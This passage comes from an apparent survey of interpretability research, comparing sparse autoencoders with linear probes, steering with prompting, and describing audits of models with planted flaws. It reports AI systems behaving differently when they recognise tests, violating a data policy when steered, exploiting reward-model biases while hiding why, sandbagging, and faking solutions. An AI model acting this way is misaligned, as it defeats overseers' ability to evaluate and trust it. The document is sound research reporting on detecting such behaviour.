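Another circuit, found in an easily traced model, counts brackets. It estimates how deeply a list is nested by averaging an "open bracket" signal over the whole text. Gao and colleagues predicted that a very long list would dilute the average and make the model close too few brackets, and it did. Ordinary models of similar ability, which are much harder to trace, made the same mistake.

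Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as ordinary models of the same ability. The researchers had difficulty keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they think such models are unlikely ever to match the most capable ones. Even in these small models, they spent about a day on each of the three circuits they interpreted by hand, and they had chosen those circuits because they seemed simple.

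They also trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate between the two models' activations. Editing the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translating the edit made the ordinary model much more likely to use the other mark. A second test had a weaker effect. They suggest applying the method to a narrow but important topic such as deception, instead of trying to explain the whole model. That seems a more realistic goal, though the published tests involved only punctuation and line breaks in code.

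*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that people can interpret a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models one at a time, a far higher share than in ordinary models. For larger models, some of the progress in 2026 was in finding or describing their parts, as in the study of role-play jailbreaks and the neuron descriptions by Tigges and colleagues. In their survey from late 2026, Barez and colleagues still warn that the gap between what models can do and what people understand about them may widen as models develop reasoning that researchers cannot yet trace.

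Another response is to share the work or automate it. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced software that lets anyone make attribution graphs for popular models with published weights. AI agents could take over much of the labelling and grouping, which take up most of the human hours. Checking their work is difficult because the best-understood circuits are also the most widely discussed, so an agent that appears to discover one may only be remembering it. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces an answer in which GPT-5 describes the indirect object circuit, including the name mover and S-inhibition heads, but credits it to Anthropic instead of Redwood Research, the non-profit laboratory that did the work.

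## Detecting a known property: sparse autoencoders against linear probes

Researchers can easily test a detector against labelled examples, whereas they have no known correct answer to check a circuit against. A developer who wants to detect harmful prompts can train a linear probe on a model's activations, build a second detector from the latents of a sparse autoencoder (SAE), and compare their scores on the same prompts. The SAE detectors have usually scored lower, and researchers disagree about why.

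### Two classifiers for the same activations

A linear probe computes a score from an activation *h*,

*s* = *w* · *h* + *b*

and converts it to a probability, *p* = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ). Training adjusts *w* and *b* to lower the average loss, which is −log *p* for an example with the property and −log(1 − *p*) for an example without it. A score of 1 gives a probability of 0.73, for instance, and costs 0.31 if the property is present and 1.31 if it is absent. Researchers usually add a penalty on large weights so that the probe relies less on accidents of the training set.

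The rival method, a sparse probe, uses the SAE's latents instead:

1. Pass each activation through the SAE's encoder to get the strength of every latent.
2. Average each latent's strength over the examples with the property and over those without it, and keep the *k* latents with the largest difference.
3. Fit the same kind of classifier to those *k* numbers.

An activation in Gemma 2 9B has 3,584 numbers, so an ordinary (dense) probe has 3,584 weights, while a sparse probe with *k* = 20 has 20.

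Many researchers expected this restriction to help on unfamiliar data. Smith and colleagues distinguish three kinds of pattern that a probe can pick up. Noise is specific to the training examples and does not affect a probe trained on enough data. A spurious correlation holds throughout the original data source but fails elsewhere, as when all the harmful prompts come from a collection with its own style of punctuation. The true signal holds everywhere. A dense probe can put a little weight on many spurious cues, but they thought a sparse probe would have to rely on a few latents for ideas such as danger or violence, which should still apply to new prompts.

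These studies usually measure a detector by its AUC, the probability that it scores a random example with the property higher than a random example without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect detector has an AUC of 1.

### Harmful intent in Gemma 2 9B

Smith and colleagues tested the idea on the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, using activations from layer 20. The detector had to recognise that a user wanted something harmful, whether or not the model went on to refuse. The harmful prompts came from HarmBench and the harmless ones from Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions. Both datasets are public. The researchers added jailbreaks to some harmful prompts. They also made some harmful prompts innocuous, for example by asking only how many words the text contained, so that alarming words alone did not determine the label.

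They used 4,046 examples for training and 1,014 for validation. They also used 3,850 out-of-distribution examples from different collections, including one of harmless prompts that models often refuse by mistake. These examples included two jailbreak styles and two innocuous rewordings absent from the training data. Where the jailbreaks differed in strength, they trained on the weaker ones to make the final test harder.

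The dense probe scored 1.0 on the training and validation sets and 0.999 on the out-of-distribution set. The best single latent could not fit even the training set. A sparse probe with about 20 latents fitted the training set and did well on similar prompts, but it was distinctly worse than the dense probe on out-of-distribution prompts, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted.

They suspected that the SAE's training data contained too little conversation, since it included no replies from the chat model. Fine-tuning the SAE on chat data closed about half the gap. Training new SAEs entirely on chat data gave similar results.

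Dense probes trained on the SAE's reconstructions instead of the original activations had an AUC only about 0.002 lower on familiar prompts, but 0.048 lower on new ones, or 0.039 lower with the fine-tuned SAE. With the 0.048 drop, the probes ranked about one positive-negative pair in twenty in the wrong order, instead of about one in a thousand. A developer who tested only on familiar prompts would hardly have noticed the loss.

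The baseline scored 0.999, so the SAE could hardly have beaten it, and the experiment covered one concept in one model. But the researchers had chosen the task because they thought SAEs might do better on it, and they would have been encouraged even if the SAE had scored slightly below the baseline.

### A test on 113 datasets

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) made a much broader comparison. They collected 113 datasets with yes-or-no labels, such as whether a headline ran on the front page or whether one sentence follows logically from another. Most of their results are for Gemma 2 9B, and they repeated the main ones on Llama 3.1 8B.

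They asked how much a practitioner would gain from having SAE probes as an option. For each dataset, they trained five kinds of classifier on the raw activations, including logistic regression (the linear probe described above) and small neural networks. They picked the one that did best on validation data and recorded its AUC on separate test data. Then they repeated the procedure with SAE probes among the candidates.

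With plenty of balanced data, an SAE probe was the best candidate on 14 of the 113 datasets, yet the average test score fell slightly. An extra option can lower the score because the method that looks best on validation data may just have been lucky. The researchers then tried four harder settings, where they thought a small set of meaningful latents would be more useful:

| Setting | What they varied |
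|---|---|
| Scarce data | From 1,024 training examples down to 2 |
| Class imbalance | From 5% to 95% of examples with the property |
| Label noise | Up to half of the training labels flipped |
| Shifted test data | Eight datasets whose test prompts differed from the training prompts, for instance in language |

In the last two settings the validation data would have been misleading, so an SAE probe was compared directly with logistic regression. SAE probes gave no average improvement in any of the four settings.

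A latent can be narrower than its description. For example, one described as detecting mentions of living rooms scored 0.99 at recognising the phrase "living room" in English text, but only 0.64 on French translations of the prompts. It did not fire on the French phrase.

Several early successes for SAEs also disappeared once the researchers improved the baselines. In one set of tests, they let the SAE probe use each latent's highest value anywhere in the prompt, while the baselines saw only the last token. The SAE probe then won on 19.6% of datasets, up from 2.2% when it used only the last token. When they added a baseline that learns which tokens to attend to, the SAE probe's share fell to 8.7%. Anthropic researchers had earlier reported a slight advantage for SAE classifiers, but on a single dataset and with a baseline that combined tokens in a weaker way. In *Takeaways From Our Recent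 Work on SAE Probing*, Kantamneni and Engels write that better baselines repeatedly erased apparent SAE successes, and that this was discouraging because they had wanted SAEs to win.

Across eight SAE architectures published between October 2023 and December 2024, newer designs tended to do slightly better at probing, but the trend was not statistically significant.

### Cases where SAE probes did better

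Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025) describes the clearest exception. Goodfire and Rakuten, a Japanese technology company, wanted to detect names, addresses and other personal information in messages to Rakuten's AI agents. For privacy reasons, they trained the detectors on artificial messages. SAE probes on Llama 3.1 8B generalized to real messages considerably better than probes on raw activations, including probes that learned which tokens to attend to, and Rakuten put the SAE probes into use.

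Goodfire sells interpretability, so it had an interest in this outcome. But it also reports that a simpler method, fine-tuning a much smaller language model for the task, matched the SAE probe at finding exact pieces of personal information and beat it when finding at least half of each piece was enough.

Goodfire suggests several reasons why its results differ from the earlier ones. The change from artificial to real data may have been larger than in earlier work, and the detector had to label individual tokens. Many messages were in Japanese, which Llama 3.1 8B handles less well than English. On English-only data, the SAE probe did not beat the ordinary probe. The SAE also had only eight times as many latents as the activation had dimensions, compared with 32 times in most earlier work, which may have reduced feature splitting.

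*Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) found a similar exception for images, where SAE features did better than the original embeddings on out-of-distribution data. These cases make it hard to say that SAE probes always generalise worse, but developers can't yet tell from them in advance when an SAE probe will do better.

### Labels, lost information or a missing concept

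The usual gap has at least three possible causes. The labels may favour the dense probe, the SAE may lose the relevant information, or the model may have no single concept that matches the labels.

#### Labels

A dense probe can use its labels to choose any direction in activation space, while a sparse probe can only use them to combine directions that the SAE learned earlier without labels. This difference is probably not the whole explanation, because if it were, SAEs should do relatively better as labels become scarce. Kantamneni and colleagues found no such advantage, even with very few examples.

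Dense probes may also need fewer labels than expected. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, trained probes on 1 to 10 examples of spam. Pairing these with 1,750 ordinary emails, rather than an equally small number, raised AUC by an average of 0.045 for the five best types of probe. A similar change raised it by 0.055 on a test of dishonest answers. This suits safety work, which has many examples of good behaviour but few of bad behaviour. However, spam is an easy concept for a modern model, and the benefit did not clearly carry over to text messages.

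Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026), in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, trained detectors only on safe data, so that anything unusual would get a high score. Of their methods, the one that performed best on average sorts safe examples into clusters by their SAE latents and learns which latents matter in each cluster. It then flags an input if the latents for its nearest cluster reconstruct it poorly. The researchers compared this method with a Gaussian mixture, which is a standard statistical model of which activations are typical and needs no SAE.

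The table gives average AUC for the five models with at least 8 billion parameters. The second test added two kinds of harmless text absent from training. For this test, the researchers adjusted the scores of the two label-free methods separately for each cluster, using 1% of the unsafe examples and 1% of the new harmless text.

| Method | First test | Second test, after adjustment |
|---|---|---|
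| Linear probe trained on unsafe examples | 0.986 | 0.970 |
| SAE with learned latents for each cluster | 0.909 | 0.983 |
| Gaussian mixture on raw activations | 0.903 | 0.951 |

On the first test, labels improved detection much more than the SAE did. The SAE method barely beat the Gaussian mixture, and both did far worse than the probe. The gap looks even larger at a threshold a developer might use. When each detector wrongly flagged 5% of safe inputs, the probe caught 91–96% of unsafe ones and the SAE method caught 45–72%, depending on the model.

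The second test is one of the better results for SAEs in 2026, since the SAE method beat the probe on all six models, including a smaller one that the table leaves out. The comparison may favor the SAE method, because the adjustment used some of the new harmless text and the probe's training data apparently didn't. The SAE method also needed this adjustment, since a simpler version without it scored between 0.27 and 0.75 and did worse than guessing on three models. SAEs therefore seem promising for developers who have plenty of safe data and a few harmful examples, but a method that treats everything unusual as dangerous will also flag text that is unusual but harmless.

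#### Lost information

The test on reconstructions in Gemma gives the clearest evidence that the SAE loses information. It compared two dense probes with the same labels, one using the original activations and the other using the SAE's reconstructions of them. Since nothing else differed, the drop of 0.048 on new prompts must come from what the SAE discarded or distorted.

*SynthSAEBench* supports this with artificial activations that contain 16,384 known features, each defined as a direction. Linear probes for the most common features had an average F1 score of 0.974, and the best SAEs reached about 0.88. (F1 combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of real cases detected, and its maximum is 1.) The concepts existed in these activations, so a missing concept cannot explain the gap. Part of it may come from labels, which only the probes had. The SAEs had only 4,096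 latents, which may also contribute, though real SAEs probably have fewer latents than the model has features too.

The weak point of SAEs could be the encoder, which calculates all the latents in a single step. Sparse coding instead searches for the few dictionary items that best reconstruct each activation. In a toy example from *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026), this recovered new combinations of known features when SAEs could not. Linear probes also failed on new combinations when there were more features than dimensions. But a more powerful encoder doesn't always help. In *SynthSAEBench*, SAEs with an encoder that chooses latents one at a time reconstructed activations best but identified the true features poorly.

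#### No single concept

Even a perfect SAE might have no latent for harmful intent. The people who label prompts may combine many judgements about danger, legality and motive, which the model may represent separately. A dense probe can add up hundreds of weak clues, while a probe limited to 20 latents has to leave most of them out. The dense probe could therefore succeed even if the model has no single feature for harmful intent. Its success does make it less likely that the labels were too vague to learn, another possibility Smith and colleagues considered.

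There is better evidence that models lack a single concept of deception. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) found that a single probe for all kinds of deception improved AUC by only 0.032. Using the best probe for each kind would have improved it by 0.108, but the researchers chose those probes after seeing the results.

*Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026) shows how badly a probe can transfer from one kind of lie to another. On a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model, a linear probe scored 0.84 at detecting lies about the model itself, such as a claim to be human. The same probe scored 0.13 when the model falsely denied having dangerous knowledge, so it usually rated honest answers as more deceptive than the lies. A new probe trained on the second kind of lie scored 0.95, so the information was available, but in a direction that the first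 probe had not learned. However, the new probe used activations from a follow-up question about whether the last answer was deceptive.

In the same study, probes on SAE latents from Gemma 2 27B performed about as well as probes on raw activations, and neither transferred reliably between kinds of lie. SAEs compare better here than in the harmful-intent experiment, but only because the probes on raw activations also did badly. Breaking activations into latents does not seem to produce a single representation shared by several kinds of deception.

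### Was harmful intent a fair test?

Samuel Marks objected to the choice of task in the comments on Smith and colleagues' post. He argued that even if an SAE split activations perfectly into concepts that people understand, a sparse probe might not generalise much better than a dense one. In his view, the experiment instead tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few sensible concepts. If they don't, the failure counts more against interpretability in general than against SAEs. Marks thought there had been little reason to expect interpretability to help with this task.

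Neel Nanda, one of the researchers on the project, replied that developers really want to detect harmful intent, so if a probe can find it and an SAE can't, that counts against SAEs, whether the SAE is faulty or the model has no such concept. He added that the team's lower opinion of SAEs rested on several failures, not just this one.

Marks seems right about the logic, and Smith and colleagues themselves write that they became much less sure whether even an ideal SAE should win. But Nanda's point matters more to someone choosing a detector, who needs to know which one works before knowing why. The reconstruction test also partly answers the objection, because the probe was not limited to a few latents and there was still a loss specific to the SAE.

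Marks thought it fairer to let people use their understanding of the latents, for example by removing those that look irrelevant. Kantamneni and colleagues had tried something similar, using a language model to rank the latents by relevance. Keeping only the most relevant latent raised AUC on shifted data by 0.024 on one task and 0.052 on another. These gains were much smaller than the drop the shift had caused, though a person who knew the task well might have done better.

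Another commenter suggested that the SAE might have found the model's own version of harmful intent, which could differ slightly from the labellers' version. The model's version would match human labels less well but might better predict what the model will do. The commenter proposed testing whether SAEs could predict a refusal from part of a prompt. That would be a more natural task for a method meant to reveal how the model works, and a dense probe could still serve as the baseline.

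### Finding flaws in datasets

SAEs helped Smith and colleagues more before the main comparison than in it. Among the latents that best separated HarmBench from Alpaca, one seemed to respond to question marks. Only Alpaca, the harmless set, contained questions, so a detector could have done well by looking for punctuation. They also found other formatting differences, and removed them before training the final probes. The SAE therefore contributed to the dense probe's near-perfect score, because the probe might otherwise have learned the same false cues.

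Kantamneni and colleagues got a similar result with a dataset of human and ChatGPT text. One SAE latent separated the two with an AUC of 0.82, but it fired mainly on full stops and other punctuation. The AI text was more likely to end in a full stop and the human text in a space. They then found the same flaw without an SAE, by running an ordinary probe on 2.8 million tokens of general text and looking at the tokens it scored highest.

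They also found a latent that fires on ungrammatical sentences. Many of its apparent mistakes on CoLA, a standard grammar dataset, were sentences that the dataset wrongly labelled as grammatical. The majority vote of three language models differed from 25% of the labels in a sample of 1,000. Logistic regression could also find such errors, but the single latent was more accurate on the mislabelled sentences, perhaps because it had too few adjustable weights to learn the wrong labels. Its overall accuracy was about the same, so it must have done worse on the correctly labelled sentences.

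The SAE's advantage in this work was mostly convenience. Kantamneni and Engels found it considerably easier to read existing descriptions of latents than to work out what a dense probe had learned. They also think their simpler method would miss a false cue that was only second or third in importance, because a dense probe merges all its cues into one score. The SAE also doesn't have to be for the model being monitored, because the flaw is in the data and an SAE for any suitable model may reveal it.

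*Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) argues that SAEs are best suited to tasks where nobody knows in advance what to look for. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* applies this idea to collections of text, using SAE latents to find how two datasets differ or which properties tend to occur together. Once a researcher has spotted a suspicious property this way, they can label some examples and train a linear probe to detect it.

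## Changing what a model does: steering and unlearning against prompting and fine-tuning

Developers usually change a model's behaviour by adding instructions to the prompt or by fine-tuning, which trains the weights further on examples. Steering instead edits the activations while the model runs, without changing the prompt or the weights. It often uses the kind of direction that detects a concept, but a direction that detects a concept well is often not good for controlling the model's behaviour.

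### How steering works

The simplest steering vector is a difference in means, taken between the activations at one layer for texts that show a concept and for texts that don't:

*v* = mean(*h* with the concept) − mean(*h* without it)

In later runs, a researcher replaces each token's activation at that layer with

*h*′ = *h* + α*v*

For example, if the two averages are (3, 1) and (1, 1), then *v* = (2, 0), and with α = 1.5 an activation of (1, 4) becomes (4, 4). A negative α suppresses the concept. Researchers try many values of α, because if it is too small the output doesn't change, and if it is too large the output becomes repetitive or doesn't address the user's request.

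An SAE already contains a direction *d* for each latent, so nobody has to collect examples of the concept. Someone only has to find a latent with a suitable description. The researcher can add α*d* in the same way or clamp the latent to a fixed value, a method that Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, set out. They encode the activation, set the latent's strength *z* to α, decode, and add back whatever the SAE had failed to reconstruct. Everything else cancels, which leaves

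*h*′ = *h* + (α − *z*)*d*

Clamping therefore makes a large change where the latent was inactive and none where its strength was already α.

### AxBench

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared these methods with prompting and fine-tuning on the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. For each of two layers in each model, they took 500 concepts from published descriptions of SAE latents. Methods that needed training data got 144 examples per concept. Each method then had to make the model include a concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, in its answers to ordinary instructions. For the prompting baseline, another language model wrote a prompt asking for the concept.

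A language model rated each answer 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept, for relevance to the instruction and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean:

score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/relevance + 1/fluency)

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give an overall score of 1.5, but a single 0 makes the overall score 0, as happens when a model just repeats "bridge". For each steering method and concept, the researchers tried 14 strengths on five instructions, chose the one that scored best, and tested it on five other instructions.

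Averaged over the four layers, prompting scored 0.894. The best fine-tuning method, LoReFT, which learns a small edit to the activations, scored 0.741, and LoRA, which trains a small set of extra weights, scored 0.615. A single direction trained on the examples scored 0.543, much higher than difference in means at 0.239 and SAE latents at 0.165.

A direction that detects a concept doesn't necessarily make the model produce it. Linear probes were among the best methods at detecting the concepts, with an average AUC of 0.940, but their directions scored only 0.098 for steering. Choosing the SAE latent that best classified the training examples didn't improve steering.

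Every concept came from an SAE and had its own latent, which should have favoured SAEs. But Wu, Arora and colleagues note that the automated descriptions often name particular words and miss broader ideas, which partly explains the low scores. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) also says the concepts are often too fine-grained. Jørgensen and Hansen add that prompting can seem an unfair baseline, because developers train chat models to follow instructions. That training may well be why prompting wins, but it is no reason for a developer to avoid prompting.

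### Better latents and better vectors

As with neurons, a description of when a latent fires may not show how it affects the model's output. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) amplified a latent that fires on "primary", and the model wrote "school" repeatedly, as if "primary" had been the previous word. Amplifying a latent that promotes the word "hair" produced a coherent sentence about a girl's messy hair. They therefore measured how much amplifying each latent raised the probability of the words it should promote, and discarded those with small increases. On the 9B model, the remaining latents scored 0.546 and 0.470 at the two layers, compared with 0.191 and 0.140 in *AxBench*.

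Only part of that gain comes from the filter. Without it, Arad and colleagues already got 0.293 and 0.387, perhaps because they used different instructions or because the judge is inconsistent. The filter also drops concepts whose latents steer badly, so the higher average covers an easier set. A developer who wants a dropped concept still has no good latent for it.

The same caution applies to the results of Jørgensen and Hansen, who matched latents to the topic tags on posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, and kept only the best matches. Steering with these latents worked about as well as LoRA in several subject areas, but not as well as prompting. Jørgensen and Hansen describe the method as controlled damage to the model, more useful for research than in a product.

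*Look Before You Steer* (2026) found that, in a 9-billion-parameter model, 2.7% of the latents tested at layer 20 and 46% of those tested at layer 36 did not respond to steering at any strength tried. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found that the usual method, picking the latents most correlated with a behaviour, does not find the best ones for steering.

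Sparse features can still improve steering slightly. *Steered Generation via Gradient-Based Optimization on Sparse Query Features* (2026) steered models towards different levels of thinking, such as understanding or evaluating. On "understand", its sparse method scored 0.950, compared with 0.907 for a dense optimised method and 0.752 for a plain steering vector, so most of the improvement over the plain vector didn't require sparse features.

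Methods that train the steering vector have improved more. In *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained vectors to make an answer containing the concept more likely than an ordinary answer, and to make the ordinary answer more likely when the vector's direction was removed. This narrowed the gap between steering and prompting, but prompting still scored higher on Gemma 3 27B, at 1.547 to 1.269.

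A year later, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, passed prompting by studying what a prompt does to activations. They found that it changes some tokens strongly and barely affects others, whereas an ordinary steering vector pushes every token equally. Their method learns one direction per layer and sets its strength from each token's own activation:

*h*′ = *h* + α · ReLU(*w* · *h* + *b*) · *v*

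Training adjusts *w*, *b* and *v* so that the activations resemble those a prompt would produce. The table compares results for the layer-20 concepts on Gemma 2 9B.

| Method | Score | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Trained steering at every layer, with a strength for each token | 1.120 | Heyman and Vandeputte |
| Prompting | 1.075 | Wu, Arora and colleagues |
| Single trained vector | 0.892 | Wu, Yu and colleagues |
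| Fine-tuning with LoReFT | 0.777 | Wu, Arora and colleagues |
| Fine-tuning with LoRA | 0.602 | Wu, Arora and colleagues |
| SAE latents that passed the filter | 0.546 | Arad and colleagues |
| Difference in means | 0.322 | Wu, Arora and colleagues |
| SAE latents chosen by description | 0.191 | Wu, Arora and colleagues |

Trained steering now roughly matches prompting on this benchmark, but steering with SAE latents does not. The new method counts as a simpler white-box method under the narrow definition, although its design came from looking at activations.

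Its lead also depends on the task. On a test of formatting instructions, such as answering in three sections, the 9B model followed 71.9% of instructions with the best steering method and 85.7% with prompting. Some of these instructions contain a number or other detail that a single direction can't express. With both methods, the model followed 93.1% with almost no loss of coherence, so a developer with access to the activations can combine them.

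Steering may also be harder for users to override than a system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions. Wu, Yu and colleagues tried to stop models from following 20 rules while the user told them to ignore the system prompt. On Gemma 3 27B, suppression by steering scored 0.734, while a system prompt placed before the user's message scored 0.275. When the user did not try to override the system prompt, prompting suppressed concepts better than steering did.

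### Removing hazardous knowledge

Unlearning aims to remove knowledge from a model while leaving its other abilities intact. *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (Farrell, Lau and Conmy, 2024) tried this on two small Gemma models, using biology questions from a public test used as a proxy for knowledge relevant to weapons of mass destruction.

Farrell and colleagues found that suppressing single biology latents made a model fail some biology questions, with little effect outside biology. They had to set the latents to negative values because zero was not enough, possibly because the SAE captures only part of the information and the rest remains when a latent is off. Covering more topics required suppressing several latents at once, and the side effects then equalled or exceeded those of Representation Misdirection for Unlearning, an existing fine-tuning method.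 They concluded that SAEs or the ways of intervening on them would have to improve to be competitive. *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) argues for clamping latents only under certain conditions, which should at least reduce the damage to unrelated text.

### Finding a fact and editing it

One approach to editing a fact is to look for where the network stores it and change the weights there. In 2022 Meng and colleagues looked for facts in GPT models with causal tracing, a form of activation patching. They gave a model a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", added noise to the subject so that the model no longer answered "Seattle", and restored the original activations one place at a time. Restoring MLP activations in the middle layers was especially effective at bringing the answer back. They could change the fact by rewriting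 the weights of one such MLP, which seemed to confirm that the fact was stored there.

Hase, Bansal and colleagues tested that inference in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023). They found that tracing results were almost useless for choosing which layer to edit, and that edits could succeed in layers where tracing had not located the fact. In one variant of the editing task, tracing results were related to edit success, but the choice of layer still predicted success far better. The success of edits in other layers is less surprising given that all layers add to the same residual stream, so an edited MLP can outweigh an answer that comes from elsewhere.

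Guo, Syed and colleagues replied in *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) that the kind of localisation matters. They restricted their edits to the components that look up a fact, rather than the ones that tracing identifies as important for the output. These edits held up better when the question format changed or someone tried to retrain the lost knowledge. In *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), Zhang, Zhang and colleagues still recommend locating components before changing them, partly because some MLP weights seem to encode facts densely. Editing any of many layers may be enough to change a single answer, but understanding the mechanism seems more valuable when the knowledge has to stay removed.

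### Claude Sonnet 4.5 and evaluation awareness

The most persuasive practical case for steering comes from Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in 2025. Google DeepMind's interpretability team reports that the rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests unexpectedly fell to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and it behaved well when it recognised one. Apollo Research, an outside tester, could not rule out that this awareness partly explained the low rates of deception in its own tests (Fortune, 2025). Testers could read the model's remarks about being tested, but could not tell from them how it would act if it thought the situation was real.

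Anthropic's researchers looked in Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations for signs that it knew it was being tested. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reports that SAE latents for concepts such as "fake or suspicious content" and "rationalism and AI safety" grew stronger during training. The researchers also made vectors from contrasting prompts. *Tim Hua's Shortform* gives the example of telling the model that what follows is a fictional scenario or a real one. When the researchers subtracted these directions during the tests, the model mentioned being tested less often and sometimes behaved worse. With an evaluation-awareness vector subtracted, the rate of misalignment was roughly 8%.

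The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, Anthropic's report on the model's testing, describes a scenario in which the model had to build an accurate content filter, but a policy barred it from using 4.1 million records of real user data. The unedited model left the records out. When Anthropic suppressed the "fake or suspicious content" latent, the model trained the filter on them, while writing that this violated the policy.

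According to Google DeepMind's team, the best method was a vector from a single pair of prompts, which SAEs did not beat despite years of work on them. Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, concludes that ambitious reverse engineering had been no use for this problem. That seems slightly too harsh on SAEs, which helped show what had changed during training. But the researchers needed only access to the activations and a good idea of what to contrast. They did not need to know how the model recognises a test or why that improves its behaviour, and Anthropic acknowledges that it doesn't understand the mechanism. Recognising a test could simply remind the model of its ethical principles, so it may not have been trying to fool anyone.

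Understanding would help more with interpreting the 8%. Subtracting a vector might damage the model's judgement, or weaken a general wariness that also prevents bad behaviour in real use. Google DeepMind's team thinks ruling out such side effects is a core difficulty of this kind of work. Anthropic also ran its audits under control settings and found that the model tended to show more bad behaviour in settings where it mentioned testing less, though the trend was noisy.

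The researchers also checked whether the latents mattered when nobody edited them, using 10 responses to each of 100 scenarios designed to tempt an earlier version of the model. Among responses that did not mention testing, the latents' natural activity predicted which were misaligned only slightly better than chance. Anthropic says the latents explain at most a small part of the variation.

These checks make it less likely that general damage explains the whole effect, but they do not rule out every side effect. The 8% is good evidence that 0% was misleading, but a poor estimate of how often the model would misbehave in real use. The real rate could be higher than 8%, because the vector only partly removed the awareness. Sonnet 4.5 did not behave worse than the older Claude Sonnet 4 or Claude Opus 4.1 in any of the steering experiments, so at least some of its improvement was probably real.

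Model organisms offer a cleaner check, because researchers can know in advance how the model should act when it doesn't suspect a test. Hua reports training several that behave differently during evaluations. A black-box alternative, which Anthropic also recommends, is to make the tests more realistic. Google DeepMind's team expects this to become very difficult as models improve. In its June 2026 assessment of Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reported that the model mentioned significantly more often than earlier models that it was being tested, although this had so far affected its behaviour only modestly.

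## Finding hidden behaviour: audits with and without access to internals

When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, its researchers already suspected that the model could recognise a test, so they knew what kind of vector to build. An alignment audit, which investigates whether a model has hidden or unwanted goals and behaviours, usually starts without such a lead. Linear probes are better than SAEs at detecting known properties, but they need labelled examples, which researchers can't collect for a flaw they haven't thought of. SAEs need no labels, so audits should be where they and other mechanistic tools have the best chance of being useful. Audits also meet Marks's condition for a fair comparison, because the goal is to find the flaw and any method is allowed.

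Researchers have no complete list of an ordinary model's flaws, so they can't score an audit of it. Instead, they use model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a known flaw. One group plants the flaw, and an auditor who doesn't know what it is tries to find it. If auditors succeed more often with a tool than without it, the tool helps. The method relies on planted flaws being about as hard to find as natural ones, which they may not be.

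### The 2025 auditing game

Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes a game in which one group planted a hidden objective in Claude 3.5 Haiku and four teams tried to find it. The objective was to please reward models, the AI systems that score a chatbot's answers during training. The researchers invented 52 biases that reward models might have, such as giving high scores to any recipe that contains chocolate. They then trained the model in three ways:

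1. They trained it on AI-written documents which stated that reward models have all 52 biases.
2. They trained it to exploit 47 of the biases.
3. They trained it never to admit why it behaved this way.

The model also exploited the other five biases. Only the documents connected these with the 47, so the model had apparently learned a general aim of getting high scores, not just a list of odd habits.

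After a period of free investigation, each team received one example of the behaviour and had to explain its cause and list everything else the model did for the same reason. Three teams succeeded, and the one that failed was the only one without access to the training data. The successful teams made their breakthrough when they found the documents about reward models. They could then read the list of biases or ask the model for it.

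The teams used both black-box and white-box methods. They chatted with the model, asked it to rate its own character (it gave itself 8.5 out of 10 for sycophancy) and wrote the start of its reply, which sometimes led it to mention that it was avoiding the subject of reward models. On the best team, one researcher found the documents in 90 minutes. The team gave the model a sentence about an AI "with potentially concerning behaviors" and looked through the SAE latents it activated, one of which fired on the documents about biases.

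The researchers later used the same sentence as a query in a semantic search, which ranks documents by similarity of meaning and requires no access to the model. The search found the documents equally well, so the earlier result was weaker evidence than it first seemed that the SAE had extracted a secret from the model.

The SAE did better when the researchers started from a symptom. If the model puts chocolate in an omelette, a search for that recipe returns only other recipes. But some of the latents active while the model wrote the recipe represented reward-model biases, and switching these on and off showed that they helped cause the chocolate to appear. This is a good example of what a mechanistic tool can add. Anthropic still concludes that the work doesn't show whether interpretability helps audits in practice. Four teams are too few to compare methods, and a real model may have no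 small set of documents that explains its flaw.

*Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) describes another game in which auditors did much worse. Two of the five models deliberately underperformed on certain tests, and the auditors classified only one of the five correctly.

### AuditBench

Human teams are expensive, and they can't repeat an audit once they know the answer. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) used an AI agent as the auditor so they could run the audit thousands of times. They trained copies of Llama 3.3 70B to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, including flattering users, quietly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests and faking solutions to impossible programming problems.

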